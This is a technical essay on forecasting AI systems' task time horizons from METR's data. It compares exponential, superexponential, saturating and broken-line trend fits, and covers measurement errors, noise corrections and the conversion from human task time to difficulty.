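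One argument for using the recent window is that, since 2024, developers have trained AI systems with reinforcement learning to carry out long sequences of actions, which may have raised the growth rate. But the gains could also be a one-off boost that runs out. Kwa and colleagues have little confidence in the recent trend because it rests on only seven systems. They recommend a formal test for a change in slope but did not run one.

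Another reason for caution is that the horizon is measured in human completion time, which Nguyen and Fithian found to be a weak guide to a task's difficulty for AI systems between 2 and 30 minutes. Jumps in the horizon within that range need a different interpretation, and doublings are hardest to interpret there. The recent trend starts in that range, since Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and both versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all from 2024, had horizons between 6 and 29 minutes.

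By January 2026, the case for a faster pace was stronger. The METR note reports that horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months since the paper, or a doubling every three and a half months. The note nevertheless stands by the long-run slope and its straight-line extrapolation, which puts month-long tasks in 2030.

### What the researchers left out

The sensitivity figure does not account for future changes in the trend or for external validity, meaning whether results on the test tasks carry over to real work. These were the two biggest concerns for Kwa and colleagues, and by their own account the two-year interval covers less than half of their uncertainty.

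The test tasks differ from most jobs in that a computer can score them automatically, they don't involve other people or AI systems, and a single mistake rarely ruins the result. To study such differences, the researchers rated the longer tasks on 16 features that make work "messy". The average score was 3.2 and no task scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Each extra point lowered the success rate by about eight percentage points, but the rate of improvement was similar for messier and cleaner tasks. On tasks under an hour, success rates in both groups rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025. This suggests that messiness lowers success rates without slowing their improvement, but the evidence covers only scores up to 8, below the level of much real work.

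In a second comparison, on background knowledge, METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's own software as the people who maintained it. If a forecaster measured task length by the maintainers' time, horizons would shrink by the same factor, and at 207 days per doubling the forecast date would be 16 to 28 months later. This probably overstates the effect for month-long projects, because most of the problems took maintainers 20 minutes or less, and learning an unfamiliar program takes up a smaller share of a long project. According to the METR note, most long projects also require collaboration, while every task in the suite is self-contained. It is therefore unclear how much help from a manager or colleagues a month-long horizon would assume.

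Kwa and colleagues discuss three causes of future changes in the trend. They expect further training on long sequences of actions to speed up growth, on balance. Limits on computing power would probably slow it somewhat. The computing power used to train leading AI systems has grown at least 10,000-fold since GPT-2, and it is unclear whether developers can repeat that within five years. Third, they think the automation of AI research is likely to become substantial once horizons reach tens of hours. The frontier would pass through that range before reaching 167 hours, so their straight line leaves out an acceleration they expected before the threshold.

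Any of these could outweigh the errors in the figure. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that horizon growth is proportional to growth in computing power. In its illustrative scenario, AI systems reach month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029, a delay twice the width of METR's interval. The scenario assumes that AI systems do not speed up software research enough to make up for scarcer hardware.

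The paper's appendix also considers curves that bend. In one of them, the logarithm of the horizon itself grows exponentially:

$$\log_2 h = a + b e^{ct}$$

When $c$ is close to zero, this is almost a straight line. Kwa and colleagues decided against including the bend because the straight line already explained at least 96% of the variance in log horizons, and a dozen AI systems were too few to support extra parameters. This is a good reason to prefer the straight line as a best guess, but a weaker reason to leave the bend out of the interval, because fitting only straight lines means assuming with certainty that $c$ is zero.

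Suppose instead that $c$ is 0.1 per year, so the pace rises by about 10% a year. Over six years, the curve stays within 0.8 doublings of a straight line with the same start and end, a difference that could easily go unnoticed with only a dozen scattered points. Yet it would cover the next eight doublings in 2.9 years instead of 4.5. Kwa and colleagues accept that wide uncertainty may be appropriate for a long-term forecast, but they chose to discuss these possibilities without quantifying them.

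### The case for a simple forecast

Leaving out the automation of research makes METR's forecast easier to check. Anyone can reproduce the central estimate by multiplying eight doublings by 207 days, or substitute a different doubling time. A forecast that includes the automation of research has to assign numbers to effects that nobody has measured well, and readers may find it hard to tell which of those numbers determines the date. METR's forecast has two stated conditions, that the trend continues and that the results carry over to real work. If the date turns out to be wrong, people can investigate which condition failed.

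The forecast's weakness is that readers can easily repeat its dates without its conditions. The 80% interval looks like a prediction of when something will happen, but it only estimates when an extrapolated straight line reaches month-long tasks. According to the METR note, many people overstate the precision of the horizons and draw conclusions that the evidence doesn't fully support.

METR also published its data and code, so critics can test alternatives to its trend. Reproducing the whole analysis takes about 300,000 fits of success curves, most of them for the bootstrap, but refitting the trend takes far fewer. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits an S-shaped curve to the same public data and finds a plateau plausible. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* uses METR's newer data and reports that four trend shapes fit about equally well but give very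 different forecasts.

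## Several trend shapes fitted to the same data

METR's two-year interval depends on the assumption that log horizons keep rising in a straight line. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, fitted a straight line and three other shapes to METR's results, sampled a posterior for each, and calculated crossing dates from the draws. For a distant threshold, three of the shapes give average dates up to two and a half years apart, and the fourth almost never reaches the threshold.

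### A joint model of tasks and AI systems

Instead of working in stages as METR does, Moss estimates everything together, using item response theory, a method that exam designers have relied on since the 1960s to compare students on questions of unequal difficulty. Here the AI systems are the students and METR's tasks are the questions. Each AI system $j$ has an ability $\theta_j$. Each task $i$ has a difficulty $b_i$ and a discrimination $a_i$. The probability of success is

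$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_i(\theta_j - b_i)}}$$

When ability equals difficulty, the probability of a correct answer is one half. Discrimination sets how steeply that probability rises with ability. A question such as "what is 3×2?" has low discrimination because both strong and weak students get it right.

Ability has no natural unit, so the model ties difficulty to the time $t_i$ that the task takes a human:

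$$b_i = \alpha + \kappa \log t_i + \varepsilon_i, \qquad \varepsilon_i \sim N(0, \sigma_b^2)$$

The last term allows tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty. Moss estimates that a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard for AI systems as an average task 4.7 times as long.

Ability then depends on the release date $x_j$, in years:

$$\theta_j = f(x_j) + u_j, \qquad u_j \sim N(0, \sigma_\theta^2)$$

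The function $f$ is the trend shape, and $u_j$ is how far an AI system lies above or below the trend. Moss tried four shapes and left the rest of the model unchanged.

| Shape | $f(x)$ | Parameters | Growth of the time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | $c_0 + c_1 x$ | 2 | Exponential |
| Quadratic | $c_0 + c_1 x + c_2 x^2$ | 3 | Superexponential if $c_2$ is positive |
| Power-law | $c_0 + c_1 (x - x_0)^m$ | 3 | Superexponential if $m$ is above 1, slower than exponential if below |
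| Saturating | $c_0 + c_1 / (1 + e^{-c_2(x - c_3)})$ | 4 | Levels off at a ceiling |

In the power-law row, $x_0$ is a fixed starting date. If ability rises linearly, the horizon grows exponentially, because a task's difficulty rises with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Moss picked the quadratic as the simplest superexponential curve, called that choice "somewhat arbitrary", and gave no specific reason for adding the saturating curve.

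### From draws to crossing dates

For each shape, Moss kept 4,000 draws from the posterior. Turning one draw into a crossing date for a horizon of $H$ takes two steps. The first converts the threshold into an ability, using the draw's own values of $\alpha$ and $\kappa$:

$$\theta^* = \alpha + \kappa \log H$$

The second finds the date at which $f(x)$ reaches $\theta^*$. For the linear, quadratic and power-law trends, the dates are

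$$\frac{\theta^* - c_0}{c_1}, \qquad \frac{-c_1 + \sqrt{c_1^2 + 4c_2(\theta^* - c_0)}}{2c_2}, \qquad x_0 + \left(\frac{\theta^* - c_0}{c_1}\right)^{1/m}$$

A rising saturating trend crosses $\theta^*$ only if its ceiling, $c_0 + c_1$, is higher than $\theta^*$. Otherwise the draw counts as "never".

Errors in the task difficulties therefore affect the forecast date, as do errors in the slope. An AI system whose ability is uncertain influences the trend less than it does in METR's final fit. The first step also extrapolates the relation between difficulty and human time far beyond the longest tasks in the suite.

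Moss used the results from METR's larger task suite, up to GPT-5.2 in December 2025, and obtained these dates for a 50% chance of success:

| Trend shape | One month, mean | One month, 95% interval | 125 years, mean | 125 years, 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Sep 2028 | Mar 2028 – May 2029 | Jul 2032 | Jun 2031 – Oct 2033 |
| Quadratic | Nov 2027 | Mar 2027 – Oct 2028 | Dec 2029 | Jul 2028 – Mar 2032 |
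| Power-law | Jan 2028 | May 2027 – Jan 2029 | Jun 2030 | Dec 2028 – Jan 2033 |
| Saturating | Almost never crosses | – | Almost never crosses | – |

The month in this table appears to be a calendar month of about 730 hours, not the 167 working hours that METR counts. The linear trend has a doubling time of 4.3 months (95% interval 3.7 to 5.1), and the best AI systems of late 2025 had horizons of about five hours. At that pace, horizons would pass 167 hours in autumn 2027 and 730 hours in mid-2028, and only the 730-hour date is close to the one in the table. If the table used working hours instead, both linear dates would be about nine months earlier.

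For the one-month threshold, switching from the linear to the quadratic trend moves the mean date by ten months, somewhat less than the 14-month width of the linear interval. For the 125-year threshold, the same switch moves the mean date by 31 months, more than the 28-month width of the linear interval. The probability that horizons will reach 125 years by the end of 2030 is below 2.5% on the linear trend, because the interval starts in June 2031. It is above one half on the quadratic and power-law trends and close to zero on the saturating trend. Combining these results into a single probability requires a weight for each shape.

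The quadratic and power-law intervals for 125 years are also much wider than the linear one, at 44 and 49 months. Both shapes have a parameter for the bend, so uncertainty about the bend is now parameter uncertainty, and the draws include it. But the draws include only bends that the formula can produce, so no draw from a quadratic with positive $c_2$ levels off.

### Why the fit scores are so close

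Moss compared the shapes by leave-one-out prediction. The analyst removes one result, fits the model to all the others, and takes the logarithm of the probability that the fitted model gives to the missing result. Repeating this for every result and adding up the logarithms produces the score:

$$\text{ELPD}_{\text{LOO}} = \sum_i \log p(y_i \mid y_{-i})$$

Here $y_i$ is one result and $y_{-i}$ is all the others. In practice, software approximates the score from a single fit. Unlike a simple measure of fit, the score does not automatically improve with extra parameters, because a curve that follows the noise will predict left-out results badly.

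The four scores differ by at most about six points. If there were 3,000 results, six points would mean that the best shape gave each missing result a probability about 0.2% higher, in relative terms, than the worst shape. The average squared gap between predicted probabilities and outcomes was 0.067 for all four shapes.

Leaving out single results is also a weak test of a trend. If GPT-5.2's result on one task is left out, its results on the 200 or so other tasks still determine its ability fairly well, whichever shape the trend has. The near-tie is therefore little evidence of which shape extrapolates best. A stricter test would remove every result from the newest AI systems and predict their abilities from the older ones. This is closer to what a forecaster does, but it would leave only a handful of predictions to judge by.

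### How a small bend grows

How far a hidden bend throws off a forecast depends on how far the forecast reaches beyond the data. Suppose log horizons follow a gentle parabola with a bend of $c$ doublings per year squared, and an analyst fits a straight line to $L$ years of data. The line that keeps the largest miss as small as possible is never wrong by more than $cL^2/8$ inside the data. At a distance $D$ beyond the last data point, it is wrong by

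$$c\left(\frac{L^2}{8} + LD + D^2\right)$$

Dividing the second error by the first gives

$$1 + 8\frac{D}{L} + 8\left(\frac{D}{L}\right)^2$$

If an analyst fits a straight line to a trend that curves upward and extrapolates as far ahead as the data reach back, the gap between the line and the curve grows to 17 times its largest value within the data. In three years of data, a gap of a quarter of a doubling is easy to miss because it is smaller than the typical scatter of AI systems around a trend. The line would then be more than four doublings too low three years after the data end, and 12 doublings too low after six years.

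Moss also fitted a curve that reaches an infinite horizon on a particular date, and found that the posterior for that date was almost the same as the prior. Because the data barely constrained the date, a crossing probability calculated from this shape would mostly reflect the prior. Moss let AI coding tools choose the priors and did not test how much the results depended on them. The choice of prior probably matters little for the slope of a straight line, which the data determine well.

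The posterior for the power-law trend favours values of $m$ above 1. This is evidence against slower-than-exponential growth if the true trend is a power law, but weaker evidence against an eventual slowdown of another form, because the saturating trend fits about as well.

### Earlier data and a break in 2024

Thomas Kwa of METR, commenting on the post, pointed out that the data go back to GPT-2 in 2019. He guessed that a straight line and a slightly superexponential power law would fit the whole period best, and that the other shapes would fit poorly. Moss refitted all four shapes to the combined data from both task suites. The scores now differed by at most about three points, so the extra years did not show which shape fits best. The combined data also showed a kink just before the release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, and none of the smooth curves followed it well. Moss thinks the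 newer data alone are probably better for forecasting.

Moss wanted to try two straight lines joined at a break, but the computation would have taken too long. Korenblit, a data science undergraduate, later fitted this shape and reported the result in a reply to the post. The slope rose from 0.41 to 3.14 at the break, in early 2024. In a comparison that weights shapes by how well they predict missing results, the broken line received 64% of the weight and the single straight line received the rest. Korenblit called this a lean toward the broken line, because the two fit almost equally well.

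A break and a smooth acceleration can look alike in the data but lead to different forecasts. A quadratic fitted across the break projects continued acceleration, while a broken line assumes a single change that is already over and projects steady growth at the new pace. The choice between them depends on what caused the change. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the roughly tenfold yearly growth since 2024, attributes the faster pace to reinforcement learning and predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, when this kind of training takes up a sizable share of compute spending. That would be a second break, which none of the shapes discussed so far includes. There was no sign of one as of November 2026, since Faisal reports that horizons were still doubling every 3.6 months.

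### Fixed human times and the 80% horizon

Moss says all the intervals are too narrow because the model treats each task's human time as known exactly. Moss did not have all the individual times behind METR's averages and warned that this "could be a big deal", but Korenblit found that assuming noisier estimates changed little.

The same gap in the data lies behind a dispute about reliability. Moss argued that METR overstates current AI systems' 80% horizons, the task length at which they succeed four times in five, by about a factor of ten. There are two ways to define such a horizon:

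- The typical horizon is the length at which an AI system has an 80% chance on a task of average difficulty for its length.
- The marginal horizon is the length at which it has an 80% chance on a randomly chosen task, which may be unusually hard or easy.

The typical and marginal horizons agree at 50%, because hard and easy tasks cancel out. At 80% they differ, because an easy task can raise the probability of success by at most 20 points, while a hard one can lower it by up to 80. Moss thinks the marginal horizon is the right one for practical purposes, and at first thought METR was calculating something close to the typical one.

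Kwa replied that METR's method is closer to the marginal horizon. METR fits each success curve to all attempts at all tasks, so variation in task difficulty makes the curve shallower and lowers the 80% horizon. For one AI system, probably Claude Opus 4.5, he gave figures of 42 minutes in METR's analysis, about 110 minutes for Moss's typical horizon and 5 minutes for the marginal horizon. Moss accepted that METR's figure was not a typical horizon but doubted that it was a marginal one, because METR never explicitly averages over task difficulty.

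Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, agreed that the marginal horizon is the right target. But his Bayesian model put the 80% horizons of leading AI systems at about twice METR's figures, while Moss's marginal horizons were far below METR's. Barry suspected that his results differed from Moss's because of tasks that no human had been timed on. The lengths of these tasks are estimated, and Moss's model treats errors in the estimates as real variation in difficulty, which lowers the marginal horizon. Barry calculated horizons only for tasks with measured times. The following month, he wrote in a research note (METR, 2026) that a penalty term in METR's original curve fits had generally lowered the 80% horizons of all AI systems. Correcting this raises METR's figures and moves them further from Moss's.

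The evidence favours Kwa and Barry on the claim that METR's figures are ten times too high, but the right value is still unsettled. The twentyfold disagreement about current AI systems shifts the crossing dates by only one to two years, because it changes the trend's level but not its slope. On the linear trend, AI systems reach an 80% chance at month-long tasks in February 2029 by the typical definition and in October 2030 by the marginal one. On the quadratic trend, the dates are February 2028 and January 2029.

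### A forecast with a plateau

Moss's saturating trend puts a ceiling on ability. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, a February 2026 paper by Haosen Ge, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania, puts one on the time horizon itself. The three researchers used METR's horizons for 15 frontier AI systems, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which came out in November 2025. Their simpler curve is a logistic, or sigmoid:

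$$h = \gamma \, S(\delta_1 d + \delta_2), \qquad S(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here $d$ is the release date and $\gamma$ is the ceiling. The horizon grows fastest, in hours per month, at the inflection point, where it is half the ceiling, and then its growth slows. METR had reported that a logistic put this point far in the future. The Pennsylvania researchers' fit put it on 6 June 2025, eight months before their paper appeared.

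They also proposed a reason for a plateau. Since OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024, developers have trained AI systems to reason through a problem before they answer. If reasoning is a separate technology that multiplies what the underlying system can do, the horizon is

$$h = \gamma_1 \, S(\delta_1 d + \delta_2)\,\bigl[1 + \gamma_2 \, k \, S(\eta_1 d + \eta_2)\bigr]$$

where $k$ is 1 for AI systems that reason and 0 for the others. The first logistic describes the underlying system and the second describes reasoning. The fitted inflection dates were 21 November 2024 for the underlying systems and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. On this account, scaling up data and system size produced exponential growth until it became too expensive, and reasoning then kept the overall growth going. Progress will level off unless another breakthrough takes over.

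The paper includes a proof for a simplified case, in which capability is the product of $k$ logistic curves with evenly spaced inflection points (a different $k$ from the one above). Capability grows as $e^{kx}$ before the first inflection point, grows more slowly as each technology matures, and levels off after the last point. The growth rate can only fall in this case, because the logarithm of a logistic never curves upwards. The fitted version can reproduce the faster pace in METR's data after 2024, because reasoning switches on partway through.

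The researchers compared the curves by calculating the average squared difference between the fitted and measured horizons. The square root of this average is in minutes.

| Curve | Mean squared error | Square root, in minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Single logistic | 27.4 | 5 |
| Two-part, logistic | 203.7 | 14 |
| METR's exponential | 339.9 | 18 |
| Two-part, flexible spline | 511.8 | 23 |
| Two-part, exponential | 2,874.7 | 54 |

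The single logistic has by far the lowest error in the table, but it is the only curve there that the researchers fitted by minimising that error. METR's line minimises errors in the logarithm of the horizon, and the two-part curves maximise the likelihood of the task results. The researchers acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair, and that they tested every curve on the data they had used to fit it.

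Measuring errors in minutes also gives nearly all the weight to the newest AI systems. GPT-5 had a horizon of 137 minutes, so a curve that misses it by 10% adds 188 to the total squared error. GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes, so a curve that misses it by half adds only 4. On METR's logarithmic scale, the GPT-4 error would be far larger than the GPT-5 error. The single logistic therefore fits the last few points well, but most of the six-year trend has little influence on it. Over the last year of data, those points rose by a roughly constant number of minutes per month, as a logistic does near its midpoint.

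The researchers called continued exponential growth plausible. They said they wanted to show how fragile forecasts of it are, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own. Their analysis agrees with Moss's that such forecasts are fragile.

### Why an early logistic looks exponential

A logistic with ceiling $K$, growth rate $r$ and inflection date $t_0$ is

$$h(t) = \frac{K}{1 + e^{-r(t - t_0)}}$$

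Long before $t_0$, the exponential in the denominator is much larger than 1, so the 1 hardly matters and

$$h(t) \approx K e^{-rt_0} e^{rt}$$

Well before its inflection date $t_0$, a logistic curve with ceiling $K$ is approximately $Ke^{-rt_0}e^{rt}$, which is exponential growth at rate $r$. The ceiling and the inflection date appear only in the product $Ke^{-rt_0}$, so early data can determine that product but not $K$ and $t_0$ separately. For example, doubling the ceiling and moving the inflection one doubling time later leaves the early curve almost unchanged.

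Writing $E(t)$ for the pure exponential $Ke^{-rt_0}e^{rt}$ shows how soon the difference becomes visible. Rearranging the logistic gives

$$h = E\left(1 - \frac{h}{K}\right)$$

The logistic therefore falls short of the exponential by a fraction equal to the share of the ceiling already reached. In doublings, the shortfall is $-\log_2(1 - h/K)$:

| Share of the ceiling reached | Shortfall, in doublings |
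|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 |
| 10% | 0.15 |
| 25% | 0.42 |
| 50% (inflection) | 1.00 |
| 90% | 3.32 |

If AI systems scatter around the trend by half a doubling, a forecaster will struggle to notice the slowdown before the horizon reaches a quarter or more of the ceiling. Growth from 10% of the ceiling to the inflection point, at half the ceiling, takes 3.2 of the early doubling times. If each of those is 3.6 months, a trend that still looks exponential could reach half its ceiling in less than a year.

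When the data stop before the trend bends, the likelihood is nearly the same for every ceiling well above them, so the posterior for high ceilings keeps the shape of the prior. Suppose the data rule out ceilings below 16 hours, and a forecaster considers each doubling above that equally likely up to some limit. If the limit is ten doublings above 16 hours, the horizon can never reach 125 work-years, which is 13.9 doublings above. With the same data and a limit of 20 doublings, there is a 30% chance that the ceiling is high enough. When a saturating trend "almost never" crosses a threshold, the result may therefore depend as much on the prior for the ceiling as on the measurements.

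METR correctly objects that small changes in early data produce very different ceilings. This is a good reason not to trust a fitted ceiling, but it is not evidence that there is no ceiling. The absence of a slowdown rules out only ceilings that the trend should already have been approaching.

### What later measurements did to the plateau

The ceiling implied by the single logistic can be estimated from its inflection date, 6 June 2025. According to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, METR measured horizons of 92 minutes for o3, released before that date, and 110 minutes for Grok 4, released after it, so the curve must have been at roughly 100 minutes then. A logistic's ceiling is twice its value at the inflection point, which gives about 200 minutes, or a little over three hours. METR had added Claude Opus 4.5, with a horizon of nearly five hours, in December 2025, two months before the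 paper appeared. Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February at about 12 hours, and even the lower end of its 95% interval, 5.3 hours, is above the implied ceiling.

The two-part curve allowed more growth. The paper's long-term projection stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then flattens. METR's long-run trend, extended from o1 at 207 days per doubling, gives a horizon of about four hours in June 2026. According to the fitted inflection dates, reasoning had by then reached half its ceiling and the underlying systems more than half of theirs. Each part could at most double from there, so the horizon could at most quadruple, to about 16 hours. By November 2026, the frontier horizon was about a working week, or 40 hours. METR had changed its task suite in the meantime, so the comparison is inexact, but the change is unlikely to account for the whole gap.

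The researchers could reply that their forecast assumed no new breakthrough, and that one may have happened. But their paper gives no rule for recognising a breakthrough apart from its effect on the trend, so they could defend the forecast this way against almost any result. The simplest reading is that both fitted plateaus were too low and too early.

The measurements rule out ceilings of three hours and 16 hours, but they are still compatible with a later plateau, such as one at 200 hours. At a horizon of 40 hours, a curve with a 200-hour ceiling would be only a third of a doubling below the exponential, well within the scatter between AI systems. If its early doubling time were 3.6 months, the curve would reach its inflection in mid-2027 and pass 167 hours around March 2028, eight months later than the exponential. It would never reach 730 hours. Repeated failures of plateau forecasts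 would count against the method of reading an inflection date off the latest few points, but less against the general claim that growth must slow eventually, because that claim does not specify a date.

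## Errors and scales in the capability measure

The points on METR's chart are estimates, and errors in them can make a forecast wrong even if the trend is fitted well. The newest AI systems are the hardest to measure because few tasks are long enough to challenge them, yet their horizons strongly influence the direction of a fitted trend. The chart's vertical axis measures capability in hours of human work, but other scales are possible, and a trend that is straight on one scale can curve on another.

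### Six estimates for Claude Opus 4.6

In his March 2026 research note for METR, Alexander Barry examined how much the horizons depend on choices in the analysis. He focused mainly on Claude Opus 4.6, which then had the longest horizon, at 11 hours 59 minutes. The suite had about 230 tasks in about 80 families, and none was longer than 30 hours.

An AI system's measured horizon can depend heavily on which tasks are in the suite. When Barry left out the public tasks, about 15% of the suite, the horizons of most AI systems changed by 5 to 10%, but that of Claude Opus 4.6 fell by 40% (0.7 doublings), to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop came from RE-Bench, a set of five machine-learning research tasks. On four of them, Claude Opus 4.5 had succeeded in at most half of its attempts, while Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in at least 86%. The scores are probably genuine, because Anthropic told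 METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and Claude Opus 4.6 is generally strong at this kind of work.

The choice of success curve also affects the estimated horizon. METR's logistic curve implies near-certain success on very short tasks, but AI systems occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial. A failure where the curve predicts a 99.9% chance of success lowers the log-likelihood ten times as much as a failure where it predicts 50%, so these failures make the whole fitted curve shallower. For the strongest AI systems, this lengthens the 50% horizon, because there are no tasks over 30 hours to keep the curve low at those lengths.

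Barry demonstrated the effect by altering the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task under 15 minutes. Its horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though its record had improved. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours. The two can move in opposite directions because METR calculates both from the same two parameters:

$$h_{80} = h \left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

A steeper curve has a larger $\beta$, which brings the 80% horizon closer to the 50% horizon $h$. METR warned in January 2026 that an AI system's 80% horizon can fall when the system gets better at very hard tasks, because this improvement can flatten the curve.

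Barry then tried 11 other methods, including curves with thicker tails, least-squares fits and simple rolling averages. For Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 between reasonable methods, and the 80% horizon by a factor of two. He also tested how well the main methods predicted results on task families left out of the fit. The best predictor was a logistic curve with the same $\beta$ for every AI system, which puts the 50% horizon at about 8 hours 20 minutes.

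Human times are noisy too. Barry estimated that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' guesses fall within a factor of four. The longest recorded lengths are disproportionately overestimates, so an AI system that completes those tasks gets credit for longer tasks than it did. Capping every task at eight hours lowered the 50% horizons of recent AI systems by 10 to 15%.

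To estimate the full effect, Barry used a method called SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate". Nobody can take the noise out of the recorded lengths, but an analyst can add more and see what happens. For each noise level, he created 200 datasets with randomly altered task lengths and refitted the horizons. He then fitted the curve

$$h(\lambda) = h(0)\,e^{c\lambda}$$

where $\lambda$ is the amount of added noise and $\lambda = 1$ means as much again as the data already contain. Setting $\lambda$ to −1 gives an estimate of the horizon without noise. For Claude Opus 4.6 this was 7 hours 38 minutes, 36% below the published figure. The method extrapolates into a region where there can be no data, and when Barry added noise equal to the existing amount, the effect ranged from no change to a 150% increase. He could not rule out a true reduction of anywhere from zero to 60%.

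| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | Doublings below the published figure |
|---|---|---|
| Published method | 11 h 59 min | – |
| Same slope for every AI system | about 8 h 20 min | 0.5 |
| Noise correction, same slope | 7 h 51 min | 0.6 |
| Noise correction | 7 h 38 min | 0.7 |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | 0.7 |
| Noise correction, private tasks only | 5 h 20 min | 1.2 |

All of these values lie in the lower part of METR's 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The bootstrap interval accounts for the selection of tasks, and it extends further above the estimate than below it. It does not reflect the fact that most reasonable changes to the method would lower the estimate. A forecaster who samples a horizon from that interval therefore allows for a wide range of values, but the samples are probably still biased upwards.

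### Errors that shift a trend and errors that tilt it

As with METR's 2025 forecast, the effect of such a bias on a crossing date depends on whether it is the same for short and long tasks. Suppose a task's recorded length $t'$ is related to its true length $t$ by

$$\log_2 t' = c + (1 + g)\log_2 t$$

If $g$ is zero, the trend line moves up or down by $c$ doublings and the crossing date moves by $c$ doubling times.

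If $g$ is not zero, the error grows with task length and the measured slope is $1 + g$ times the true one. Suppose the recorded lengths are correct for one-minute tasks but half the true value for tasks of about 17 hours. The records then show nine doublings between the two instead of ten, so $g$ is −0.1. A measured doubling time of 3.6 months would correspond to a true one of 3.2 months. For a threshold another ten doublings away, the forecast crossing date would be more than three months too late, and the error would grow with the distance to the threshold.

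This difference explains why doubling times barely moved in the reanalysis by ErnestScribbler, which allowed for failed human attempts, tasks that few people had tried, and tasks whose length was only a guess. The intervals around the horizons became 14% wider. If the error from the human times is independent of the error already in the intervals, the two add in squares, so the error from the human times is about 55% as large as the other. That is substantial, but it adds little to the intervals because they were already very wide.

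Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. METR averages only the times of successful attempts, which leaves out people who might have finished if they had kept going, so its task lengths are probably too short. Most of Barry's corrections lower the horizons, but this one would make crossing dates one to two months earlier at the current pace.

ErnestScribbler could not test for one bias that might change the slope of the trend. If stronger testers attempted the harder tasks, the recorded lengths of those tasks are shorter than the time a typical professional would need. In that case $g$ is negative, and true growth is faster than measured. Testing for this bias requires data on individual testers, which ErnestScribbler has asked METR to provide.

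By contrast, Barry's noise correction flattens the trend, because it lowers the 50% horizons of recent AI systems but makes little difference to those before Claude Opus 4.5. Suppose a trend is fitted to 12 AI systems released at even intervals over two years, and the last three horizons are each too high by 0.65 doublings, the size of the correction for Claude Opus 4.6. Correcting them would lengthen the fitted doubling time from 3.6 to 4.0 months. Lowering only the latest horizons would also remove some of the apparent acceleration, which weakens the case for fitting an upward-bending curve instead of a straight line.

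### From human time to difficulty

METR's success curve has another built-in assumption, that each doubling of a task's length makes it harder for AI systems by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian relaxed it in their October 2026 reanalysis of 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. In the simpler of their two models, the probability of success $p$ is given by

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha_j - \beta f(\log_2 t)$$

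where $\alpha_j$ is the ability of AI system $j$. The function $f$ converts human time into difficulty. It is a spline, a smooth curve made of several joined pieces, and the only constraint on its direction is that difficulty never falls as tasks get longer. All the AI systems share the same $f$. Barry had tried a separate spline for each AI system, which predicted less well, probably because each one had too little data. The second model also lets tasks of equal length differ in difficulty, and allows for similarities within task families and between repeated attempts. That last allowance matters because 83% of the sets of repeated attempts were all successes or all failures, compared with the 60% that independent attempts would produce.

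The two researchers fitted their models to four-fifths of the task families at a time and predicted results on the rest. Both models scored better than the shared-slope logistic on all 12 of their measures. The fitted $f$ is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where tasks of very different lengths are about equally hard for AI systems. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. For the strongest AI systems, the new curves are nearly the same as the old ones.

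The spline matters more for thresholds beyond the data. An AI system's horizon is the length at which difficulty matches its ability, so if $r$ is the yearly growth in $\alpha/\beta$, horizons grow at a rate of

$$\frac{d \log_2 h}{dx} = \frac{r}{f'(\log_2 h)}$$

doublings a year, where $x$ is time in years and $f'$ is the slope of the conversion. A flat stretch of $f$ makes horizons leap, and a steep stretch makes them crawl, even if ability rises at a constant pace.

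The longest tasks in the data take about 30 hours, while a work-month is 167 hours, 2.5 doublings further. At 3.6 months per doubling, going from 30 to 167 hours takes nine months if $f$ keeps its slope. It takes four and a half months if $f$ becomes half as steep beyond 30 hours, and 18 months if $f$ becomes twice as steep. Nguyen and Fithian see no prior reason to expect the straight relation to continue for longer tasks. Every crossing date for a threshold beyond 30 hours, including Moss's dates for 125-year tasks, depends on an assumption about how the relation continues. Since no results on longer tasks enter the posterior, sampling from it cannot reveal an error in this assumption.

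They also found that the abilities $\alpha_j$, rescaled linearly, matched METR's log horizons almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.996$), more closely than the horizons from their own second model did. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of AI ability on these tasks, with time labels that are slightly wrong between 2 and 30 minutes. That would explain why the trend is so regular. It would also mean that the regular trend is in ability, and that using it to forecast a date for month-long tasks requires a conversion from ability to task length, which nobody has measured for tasks that long.

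### The same trend on different scales

The Epoch Capabilities Index does not use human time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduced its method to deal with saturation. A benchmark cannot distinguish between AI systems that all score 0%, or between systems that all score near 100%, so most benchmarks are informative for only a few years. The method combines many overlapping benchmarks with the same item response formula that Moss used, but with whole benchmarks in place of single tasks. Each benchmark has its own difficulty and steepness. The index covers a wide range of AI systems, but its units have no meaning outside the method. In the original paper, frontier capability rose roughly linearly, by about 0.55 units a year.

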